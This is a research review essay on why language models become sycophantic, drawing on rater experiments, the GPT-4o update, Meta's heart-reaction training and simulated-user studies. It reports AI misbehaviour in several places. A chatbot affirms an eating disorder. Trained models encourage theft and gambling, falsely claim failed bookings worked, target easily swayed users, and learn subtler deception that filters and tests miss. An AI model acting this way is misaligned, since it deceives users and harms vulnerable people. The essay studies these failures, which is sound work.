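When β is small, training increases agreement if the mean reward gap is positive, meaning that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. At larger β, a few answers with unusually high rewards can reverse this result. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of correcting answers score 0 and 5% score 3. The mean reward gap is positive, and at β = 1 training increases agreement, with m₁ = 2.7 and m₀ = 2.0. At β = 2, m₁ = 7.4 and m₀ = 21.1, so training reduces agreement because of the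 few high-scoring corrections. An average approval rate for each kind of answer is therefore not always enough to predict whether strong training will increase agreement.

To explain where a positive gap comes from, Shapira and colleagues start with raters' comparisons. They take pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the reward model can represent the raters' choices exactly, that average equals the mean reward gap. The average can be negative even when raters choose the agreeing answer more than half the time. For example, if they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative.

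The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which the user adds a wrong guess or an unjustified challenge. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and says the answer is probably yes. For each prompt, the researchers instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

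They also tested whether the gap predicts behaviour, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the theory, but the same reward model was used to measure the gap and to pick the answers. The test therefore shows how selection follows the reward, not whether people would have given that reward.

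Best-of-N can be especially sensitive to small differences in score because it uses only the order of the scores. If the flattering café answer always scores slightly higher and the model flatters 20% of the time, the best of four answers will be flattering 59% of the time, and the best of sixteen 97% of the time. Real scores vary from one answer to the next, which would weaken the effect. Meta's experiment with hearts used the best of four answers at each training step.

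The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style. The instructions to agree could have produced more encouraging or assertive answers, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for sentiment or length. The reward models were also small compared with those that leading developers use.

The covariance condition and the best-of-N result apply to any reward, including one that a developer learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The argument about comparisons doesn't carry over directly to these approval labels. For them, the mean reward gap is the average log-odds of approval for answers that agree with the user minus the average for answers that correct the user, and automatic yeses can make that gap positive. The suggestion that the bias is stronger when users rate answers to their own prompts could apply to either kind of feedback, as could the proposed penalty for agreement.

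The reward models in these tests learned from comparisons, in which raters choose between responses rather than answer yes or no. Acquiescence therefore can't explain why the models favoured agreement on so many prompts, and a model could become sycophantic without it.

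## Do raters approve of flattering answers because they tend to say yes?

Acquiescence is probably not the main reason raters approve of flattering answers. People also favour answers that agree with them when they choose between alternatives, where a habit of saying yes can't affect the result. Acquiescence could still add to the effect when raters give yes/no labels, but we found no experiment that measured how much.

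### Early evidence from comparisons

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in data that Anthropic had collected to train its models. They took 15,000 pairs of answers, each with a record of which one a crowd worker had preferred. GPT-4 then compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. A feature φ counted as 1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if neither did. The researchers fitted this model to the workers' choices:

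P(first answer preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in KTO, and each α measures how much one feature matters when the others are equal. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was always among the strongest predictors of which answer won, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Truthful answers were also more likely to win.

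This regression can't rule out that agreeing answers were better in some way that the 23 features missed. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a direct test with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. A user states each misconception and asks for a comment. One answer corrects the user without giving details, another corrects the user and explains why, and a third agrees persuasively. To make the agreeing answers as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 drafts of each agreeing answer and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

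The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with the user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, though for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Much of the apparent preference for agreement was therefore a preference for fuller answers.

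Five crowd workers also compared the explained correction with the agreeing answer in each pair. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The workers had not written the prompts and couldn't look anything up.

### When the AI takes the user's side

In three later experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people what they thought of an AI that sided with them in a personal conflict (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*). In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher they rated the affirming AI on seven-point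 scales.

| Situation | People | Quality of the response | Likelihood of using it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the affirming AI more than the one that took the other side. For the live chat in their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The ratings could therefore reflect a dislike of being condemned as much as a liking for praise. The researchers had no neutral version, partly because people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

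In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic AI, a challenging AI and a neutral AI that presented several perspectives without taking sides. The AIs were unlabeled and appeared in random order. Participants then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance.

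Two other experiments found no significant increase in approval from extra flattery. In Naveed and Fain (2026), *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 people discussed political questions with an AI and another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Each person used an ordinary model, one of two sycophantic versions, or a version told to put accuracy before agreement. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary model, but with only about 50 people per version in each study, the experiments could have missed a small difference.

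The ordinary model was already quite sycophantic. When Naveed and Fain repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, its accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 81.9% for the accuracy-first version and 8.7% for the more sycophantic of the other two.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning than if it opposed it. The difference was 59 points for a version designed to be more sycophantic. People found that version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

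These results are consistent if approval rises as an AI moves from opposing users to siding with them, then levels off or falls. The subject probably matters too, since someone describing a quarrel with a friend may want more support than someone choosing investments. The main danger of training on approval would then be that the AI learns not to correct users, even if they don't want ever more praise.

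### What the comparisons rule out

Acquiescence can't explain the preference for agreement in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment or in Sharma and colleagues' regression, because both used comparisons, which have no yes option. Ibrahim and colleagues also randomised the order of the three AIs, so a habit of picking the first one can't explain their result either.

The ratings that Cheng and colleagues collected are less decisive, because each person judged only one AI. A general tendency to give high ratings would affect both groups equally and cancel out when the groups are compared. But the affirming replies could have made people less critical, which would produce the same pattern as a higher automatic-yes share, s, for flattering answers.

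We can roughly estimate how much acquiescence might add to yes/no labels. Suppose half of raters would approve either of two answers on content, and s is again 0.17 for the agreeing answer and 0.10 for the correcting one, the gap based on Hill and Roberts' headlines. The observed approval rates would then be 58.5% and 55%, a 3.5-point lead for the agreeing answer. The largest effect in Sharma and colleagues' regression was about 6 points, so if people judge single answers by the same standards they use in comparisons, acquiescence could add roughly half as much again. This estimate depends on applying a result about headlines to AI answers.

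### Other reasons to prefer agreement

The most obvious alternative explanation is that people enjoy having someone on their side. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people who chose the sycophantic AI tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice. In a separate study of 391 people, the sycophantic AI scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognising people's strengths. Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly.

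A rater may also approve because they share the user's mistake. If the café owner believes that 400 villagers can supply 200 customers a day, she will think the encouraging answer is correct and may not be looking for flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that people often described the affirming AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that many took its support for sound judgment.

Other raters have no firm opinion and can't tell which answer is right. Sharma and colleagues' results for harder misconceptions fit this explanation, but they also fit the previous one. The researchers ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave that each misconception was true, and a false claim that a language model rates as likely to be true may well be one that many people already believe.

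*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Training on human feedback didn't make the model better at the tasks, but it made people accept more of its wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for programming problems. People faced the same kind of question before and after the model's training, so a fixed habit of saying yes can't explain the increase. Even where no such training was involved, Beck and colleagues' participants were much more likely to accept a wrong value when spotting the mistake took specialist knowledge.

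Warmth is a weaker explanation. Cheng and colleagues gave some replies the tone of a close friend and others a neutral, machine-like tone, and this had no significant effect on rated quality or willingness to use the AI again. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three AIs the same instructions on tone. Sharma and colleagues' regression included friendliness, politeness and empathy as separate features, and agreement still predicted people's choices. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery increased trust. However, taking someone's side can feel warm, so instructions can't completely separate agreement from warmth.

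### Raters who wrote the question

Most thumbs-up ratings come from the person who asked the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards learned from these ratings encourage more sycophancy than rewards learned from independent raters. They reason that people favour answers that match their own beliefs. A user who states a misconception usually believes it, while a randomly chosen rater may not.

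Suppose that people who hold a misconception choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 70% of the time, and everyone else does so 30% of the time. If a fifth of independent raters hold the misconception, the agreeing answer wins 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 38% of their comparisons. If the raters are instead the people who wrote the prompts, and all of them hold the misconception, it wins 70%. In the Bradley-Terry model, its score relative to the correction rises from −0.49 to 0.85, so the agreeing answer now gets the higher reward.

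Independent raters, who did not write the prompt, help less when a misconception is widespread. If 60% of them share it, they prefer the answer that agrees with it in 54% of comparisons.

We found no direct test of the conjecture, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' regression judged answers to messages they had written themselves, and they leaned towards agreement. The workers who judged answers to other people's misconceptions mostly preferred the correction. This is what the conjecture predicts, but the two tests used very different answers. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, affirmation raised quality ratings less when people discussed their own conflict than when they imagined someone else's. But those who imagined a conflict were told to put themselves in the writer's place, and they read one reply instead of having a conversation.

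The conjecture also makes it harder to blame yes/no labels for sycophancy. If a model trained on users' thumbs-up data were more sycophantic than one trained on paid raters' comparisons, the cause could be the yes/no format, or it could be that users were rating answers to their own questions.

### Do raters notice the flattery?

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that researchers rarely ask people whether an answer seems sycophantic. They reviewed the common tests, such as asking a model "Are you sure?" or telling it about an invented user's background, and found none that measured how people perceive the result. "Sycophancy" traditionally means insincere flattery meant to win favour. Batzner and colleagues recommend a term such as "agreeableness bias" where researchers haven't measured people's perceptions.

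A model that abandons a correct answer under pressure is unreliable whatever we call its behaviour, so the objection barely affects tests of accuracy. It matters more for explaining why raters approve of flattering answers. If raters don't recognise an answer as flattery, we can't conclude from their thumbs-up that they like flattery, because they may simply think the answer is right.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a questionnaire to measure these perceptions. In three studies, 877 people read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated statements about the chatbot. Their answers separated into three dimensions: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. People tended to judge the chatbot favourably when they saw more excitement and unfavourably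 when they saw more obsequiousness. The results for uncritical agreement were mixed. People may therefore approve less of a model that flatters them obviously, but not notice less obvious agreement.

The questionnaire is open to acquiescence. It asks people how much they agree with eight statements, and only two, both about uncritical agreement, have reversed wording. Someone who agrees with everything would describe the chatbot as excited, obsequious and trustworthy. This could inflate the favourable link with excitement, but it would tend to hide the unfavourable link with obsequiousness, which makes that finding more convincing.

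Some users notice sycophancy and object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns in 9.46% of the online discussions it examined, including fears that ChatGPT would validate harmful thoughts.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A single experiment could test these explanations against each other. Participants would each write to a chatbot about something they believe, on topics where the researchers know the right answer. A model would write one answer that agrees with the participant's mistake and one that corrects it, with similar length and tone. The researchers would then randomly vary four things:

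- **Format:** the rater judges one answer, or chooses between the two.
- **Wording:** the question asks whether the answer is good or whether it is bad. In a comparison, it asks which answer is better or which is worse.
- **Answer:** a rater who judges only one answer sees either the agreeing or the correcting one.
- **Prompt:** the rater judges answers to their own message or to another participant's.

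Each cause predicts a different pattern.

| Cause | Which answer wins a comparison? | Effect on yeses to "Is the agreeing answer bad?" | Own prompt or another's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Neither gains | More yeses | No clear difference |
| Leniency | Neither gains | Fewer yeses | No clear difference |
| Liking to be agreed with | Agreeing | Fewer yeses | Stronger on own |
| Sharing the mistake | Agreeing | Fewer yeses | Stronger on own, unless the other rater has the same belief |
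| Being unable to check | The more convincing one | Fewer yeses if the agreeing answer is more convincing | Similar |
| Warmth | The warmer one | Fewer yeses if the agreeing answer is warmer | Similar |

Asking the reversed question, whether an answer is bad, identifies acquiescence. Suppose 65% of raters say the agreeing answer is good and 64% say the correcting answer is good, so the two look about equally popular. When asked whether the answer is bad, 65% say yes for the agreeing answer and 46% for the correcting one. The yeses add up to 130% for the agreeing answer and 110% for the correcting one, so s, the share of raters who say yes automatically, is 0.3 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Without the automatic yeses, true approval is 50% for the agreeing answer and 60% for the correcting one.

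Raters may favour an answer that agrees with them because they share its mistake or because they like being agreed with personally. To tell these causes apart, researchers could ask raters what they believe, then show some of them a message in which someone else makes the same mistake they do. If the shared mistake explains the preference, these raters should favour the agreeing answer as much as they do on their own prompts. If they mainly like being agreed with personally, the preference should weaken. Letting half the raters look up the facts would test whether raters approve wrong answers because they can't check them.

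The experiment would need many participants if the effect is small. At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 in s between agreeing and correcting answers would require about 200 judgments for each combination of answer and wording, or 800 in all. A difference of 0.07, closer to what surveys suggest, would require about 1,600 per combination, or 6,400 in all. Comparing raters' own prompts with other people's would require at least twice as many.

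## What happened when models were trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down?

Chatbots trained on users' approval became warmer or more agreeable, but none of the best-documented cases shows that acquiescence was the reason. In each case, people (or programs standing in for them) seem to have responded to what the answers contained. Their approval didn't reflect problems such as errors they couldn't see and harm that came later.

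### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

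By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

In a short explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The first account suggests OpenAI already used these ratings in some way, so the update may have changed how much they counted. OpenAI did not give the new signal's weight in either account.

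OpenAI knows what it changed and what its tests found, but is much less sure which change caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that the combination may have made the model sycophantic. It believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The most direct check would be to retrain the same update without the thumbs signal, but neither account describes such a test.

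The explanation about the primary signal is plausible, and it doesn't require much bias in the clicks. Suppose the primary signal scores a correcting answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the correcting answer leads by 0.4 points overall. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, even though users' clicks haven't changed. Even if the thumbs signal scored both answers equally, the same change in weights would reduce the correcting answer's lead from 0.8 to 0.6 points.

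### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it. Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good, but no test that could block a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update based on that result. The software developer Simon Willison considered this the biggest mistake, because OpenAI had trusted its metrics over people who had noticed a problem.

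The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the same kind of feedback that helped train the model. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should do well on that measure regardless of why users click.

Acquiescence is an unlikely reason, since ChatGPT's users, like Meta's, click by choice rather than in reply to a question. OpenAI's A/B tests also use side-by-side comparisons. If the new version won those too, people must have preferred something about its answers, but OpenAI didn't publish the results for each measure.

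OpenAI's own explanation was that it relied too much on short-term feedback, which is a different fault. The café owner clicks thumbs-up the day she reads the answer, but the lease ruins her a year later. Her rating can sincerely and carefully reflect how the answer seemed to her and still be useless as a measure of the advice. Repetition may matter too, since a compliment that pleases someone once can irritate them by the twentieth conversation.

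OpenAI did not abandon thumbs data afterwards. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its release process and let some users try new versions early. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

### Meta's hearts

Meta's experiment with heart reactions included a controlled comparison, which the GPT-4o case lacks. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to a reward model's predictions of hearts, then randomly assigned users to the versions. Each version received at least a million prompts.

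The team had chosen hearts partly because they predicted whether people came back. New users who marked a ten-percentage-point higher share of answers with a heart on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis adjusted for how much people had used the chatbot on the first day. Hearts therefore have some connection to a longer-term outcome, although people can return to a chatbot that gives them bad advice.

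The reward model predicted hearts well. Given one answer with a heart and one without, it ranked the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
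| 0 | None (baseline) | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts were so rare that the 28% gain amounts to only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a 95% range from less than 1% to about 19%.

Both trained versions sounded more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight also learned to say goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished the user well and said "bye" each time. People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model learned this pattern, so training led the chatbot to say goodbye early.

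But the goodbyes can't explain much of the gain. The share of answers containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points. If each of those extra answers had twice the usual 0.1% chance of a heart, they would account for about 2 of the 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. Most of the increase must come from something else, probably the warmer tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

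Han and colleagues found that hearts tended to conflict with safety but generally went together with helpfulness, so the lower helpfulness score doesn't necessarily mean that users give hearts to unhelpful answers. They attribute the loss to competition between the goals, since training a model more to earn hearts leaves less training for improving it in other ways.

A fixed habit of approving is unlikely to explain the gain in hearts, because assignment was random and changing the answers changed the clicks. But a warm answer might still draw more automatic hearts from people who barely read it, and the experiment could not detect this.

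There is much better evidence that hearts were an incomplete measure. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users seldom put a heart on a refusal, and filtering the training data barely helped. Meta therefore considered the model useful mainly for tone and style. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce warmth. It doesn't show sycophancy in the stricter sense, because Han and colleagues didn't test whether the chatbot agreed with more of its users' mistakes.

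The team also tested whether separate yes/no labels are worse training data than comparisons. They took a public set of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the full pairs, so the format itself loses little information. But as in the KTO experiments, the labels were made from comparisons, so they can't be used to measure how much harm a real habit of approving would do.

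### Simulated users who are easily swayed

An earlier simulation went further than either company could with real people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model with KTO, the method for learning from single yes/no labels, using other language models to play the users and rate the answers. The model had already had safety training and initially behaved well in most of the test situations.

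| Situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tempted by gambling, drugs or theft talks to a chatbot therapist | Support for the temptation | To encourage it |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | To say the booking worked, or to discourage the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something risky | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
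| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from work. The trained model called the plan clever, advised her to keep a close eye on the stock and told her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

Few real users would approve of such an answer, so the researchers also tried the therapy conversations with a mix of users, only 2% of whom were easily swayed. They described these users to the model as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage bad habits in that 2% and gave everyone else sensible advice.

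Even if few users are easily swayed, a model can raise its average rating by encouraging only them. Suppose encouragement raises an easily swayed user's rating by four points and lowers anyone else's by four. If 2% of users are easily swayed, encouraging everyone would reduce the average rating by 3.84 points, but encouraging only the 2% would raise it by 0.08. The model therefore gains by learning to recognise them. In another run, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, rather than something obvious like gullibility, and the model learned to encourage bad habits in users who liked red. When the opening messages gave no clue, it used the rest of the conversation, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily swayed users and 20% of the others.

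Williams and colleagues had simulated users rate each answer from 1 to 10. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. Adding two points to every rating wouldn't have changed which conversations fell into each group. Acquiescence, in the sense of a general lean towards approval, therefore couldn't have affected the training, yet the model still became extremely sycophantic.

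The approvals came from other causes. In the therapy and political conversations, the simulated users liked support and agreement. In the booking conversations, they couldn't see that the tool had failed, so even a careful user would have approved the lie. In all these cases, approval measured the wrong thing. The researchers built these cases in, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how common such approval is among real people. They also made the booking tool fail every time to see what the model would do. Their labelling rule may also have made the small group easier to find, because 2% of conversations could fill almost a third of the top sixteenth.

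Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit this way. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages and stored history give it much more information about that user.

### The fixes that failed

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training data into each round. Even when it made up 75% of the total, it did little to stop the harmful advice.

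They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best, and in some situations the model being trained learned subtler harmful behavior. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had worked and instead steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel. The filter was given the failed booking and an explicit instruction that hiding it counted as deception, but it still missed many of these cases.

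In the therapy and political conversations, the filter recognised most of the harmful answers, but borderline ones got through. Training rewarded those, which still pushed the model towards worse answers.

Standard tests didn't reveal the damage either. Even when all the simulated users were easily swayed, training often didn't change the model's scores on a toxic language test and two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues. When only 2% of users were easily swayed, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores but didn't make the therapy advice much safer. A general sycophancy test, which OpenAI lacked in April 2025, might therefore catch a model that flatters everybody but miss one that flatters only a few vulnerable people.

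### What laboratories do now

OpenAI now trains directly against sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its slower reasoning model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers from the fast model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The baseline was the GPT-4o then in use, so the withdrawn version didn't inflate the drop.

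These results are encouraging, but a model trained on a score tends to improve on it, even if the behaviour has only become harder to detect. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that subtler sycophancy is a large short-term improvement but warns that it could be more dangerous later, because users won't notice it. The bookings in Williams and colleagues' simulation are a small example of that process.

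OpenAI still uses user behaviour in training. GPT-5 includes a router that selects either the fast or the reasoning model to answer, and it is trained on when users switch models, which responses they prefer and whether answers are correct. Meta also used clicks as a secondary signal when training the AI characters that Nie and colleagues described.

Laboratories have also begun to measure effects that a single click can't show. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and added a test of emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. By September 2026 it had a version for users under 18, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test consists of difficult cases, so its scores don't show how often problems occur in ordinary use.

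Anthropic studied real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, where there is often no fact to check (quoted in Willison, 2026). An average across all topics would hide these differences, much as it hid the vulnerable 2% in the simulation. The figures can't be compared with OpenAI's because the two companies used different conversations and definitions.

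A model can also easily get a low sycophancy score by discouraging everyone. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy was markedly lower than in Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had increased slightly. Counting both kinds of failure is sensible, because a model should warn the café owner with 400 neighbours but also tell someone with a sound plan that it is sound.

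Automatic graders can also be biased toward answering yes, and the wording of their question would determine whether this raises or lowers the measured rate of sycophancy. Suppose 9% of conversations are sycophantic, and a grader answers yes a tenth of the time regardless of the conversation and correctly otherwise. It will report a rate of 18% if it is asked whether the chatbot was sycophantic, but its answers will imply a rate of only 8% if it is asked whether the chatbot avoided sycophancy.

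## Do AI graders asked yes/no questions share the bias?

AI graders often approve bad work, but they don't share people's general tendency to say yes. Some models lean towards yes and others towards no, and the lean can change with the wording of the question. They seem to approve bad work mainly because they fail to notice its faults.

This matters because models now give much of the feedback that people used to give. Gupta and Joshi describe how training with automatic checks has spread from maths and programming to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where a language model often has to check the answers. Developers may give the model a checklist, or rubric, and ask whether the answer meets each criterion. For the café answer, one criterion might be "compares the customers needed with the village's population". Each yes adds points, or subtracts them if the criterion describes a fault.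 *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of these rubrics, includes the fault "Is overly verbose".

### Agreeing with a statement

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on about 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts, in English, German and Polish. The neutral form of each question offered a choice, such as whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Other forms included "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

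In English, the models said "no" to yes/no questions more often than they chose "void" on neutral ones, the opposite of what they would do if they acquiesced like people. The number of answers on the "void" side rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. GPT-4o chose "void" for 37% of the neutral questions but said "no" to 63% of the yes/no ones. Braun concluded that models lean towards the word "no" in English, whether it means agreement or disagreement, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

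That conclusion is doubtful. For the "disagree" questions, Braun compared the number of noes with the number of "void" answers, although "no, I don't disagree" means "valid". The usual test for acquiescence avoids this problem by adding up the yeses to the two opposite questions. Braun's English counts give these results, with totals calculated before rounding:

| Model | First option in the neutral form | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" | Total yeses |
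|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% | 98% |

By this test, four of the five models lean towards yes and GPT-4o barely leans. The totals range from 85% to 134% in German and from 107% to 162% in Polish. A model that misreads "disagree" as "agree" could also have a total above 100%, but only if it mostly agrees, and Mistral and the larger Llama did not.

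The apparent lean towards no may come from the neutral form, which always listed first the option that later became "yes". A habit of picking the first option would have made the yes/no answers look negative by comparison. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found differences between models, with some strongly biased towards yes and others strongly towards no.

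Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, also separated several causes of a "no" answer. Huang had ten recent models judge moral dilemmas, varying whether the question said "approve" or "oppose", which option came first, and whether the options were yes and no or neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale where −1 means always answering no, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91. Nearly all of this bias came from the word "no" and its position, and the model showed no clear preference for a negative verdict.

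GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on the yes/no questions, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. A pull towards the word "no" may have hidden this in the yes/no format. Luna's affirmative pull is the closest thing here to human acquiescence, and it fell to 0.22 when the model reasoned more.

These pulls mattered most when a model was close to undecided. In a slightly simplified form, with new letters, Huang's model of the answers is:

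P(yes to "approve?") = σ((θ + m)/w)

P(yes to "oppose?") = σ((m − θ)/w)

Here θ is the model's own view, from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour), m is the pull towards yes, and w sets how gradually the answer changes as the view changes. Suppose m and w are both 0.2. A model with no view says yes to each of the two questions 73% of the time, so the two rates add up to 146%. For a model fully in favour, they add up to only 102%.

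This is the shift model from the survey literature, in which a strong opinion outweighs the tendency to agree. If graders behave the same way, a single automatic-yes share describes them poorly. Wording would then matter little for an obviously bad answer and a lot for a borderline one.

### Approving a piece of work

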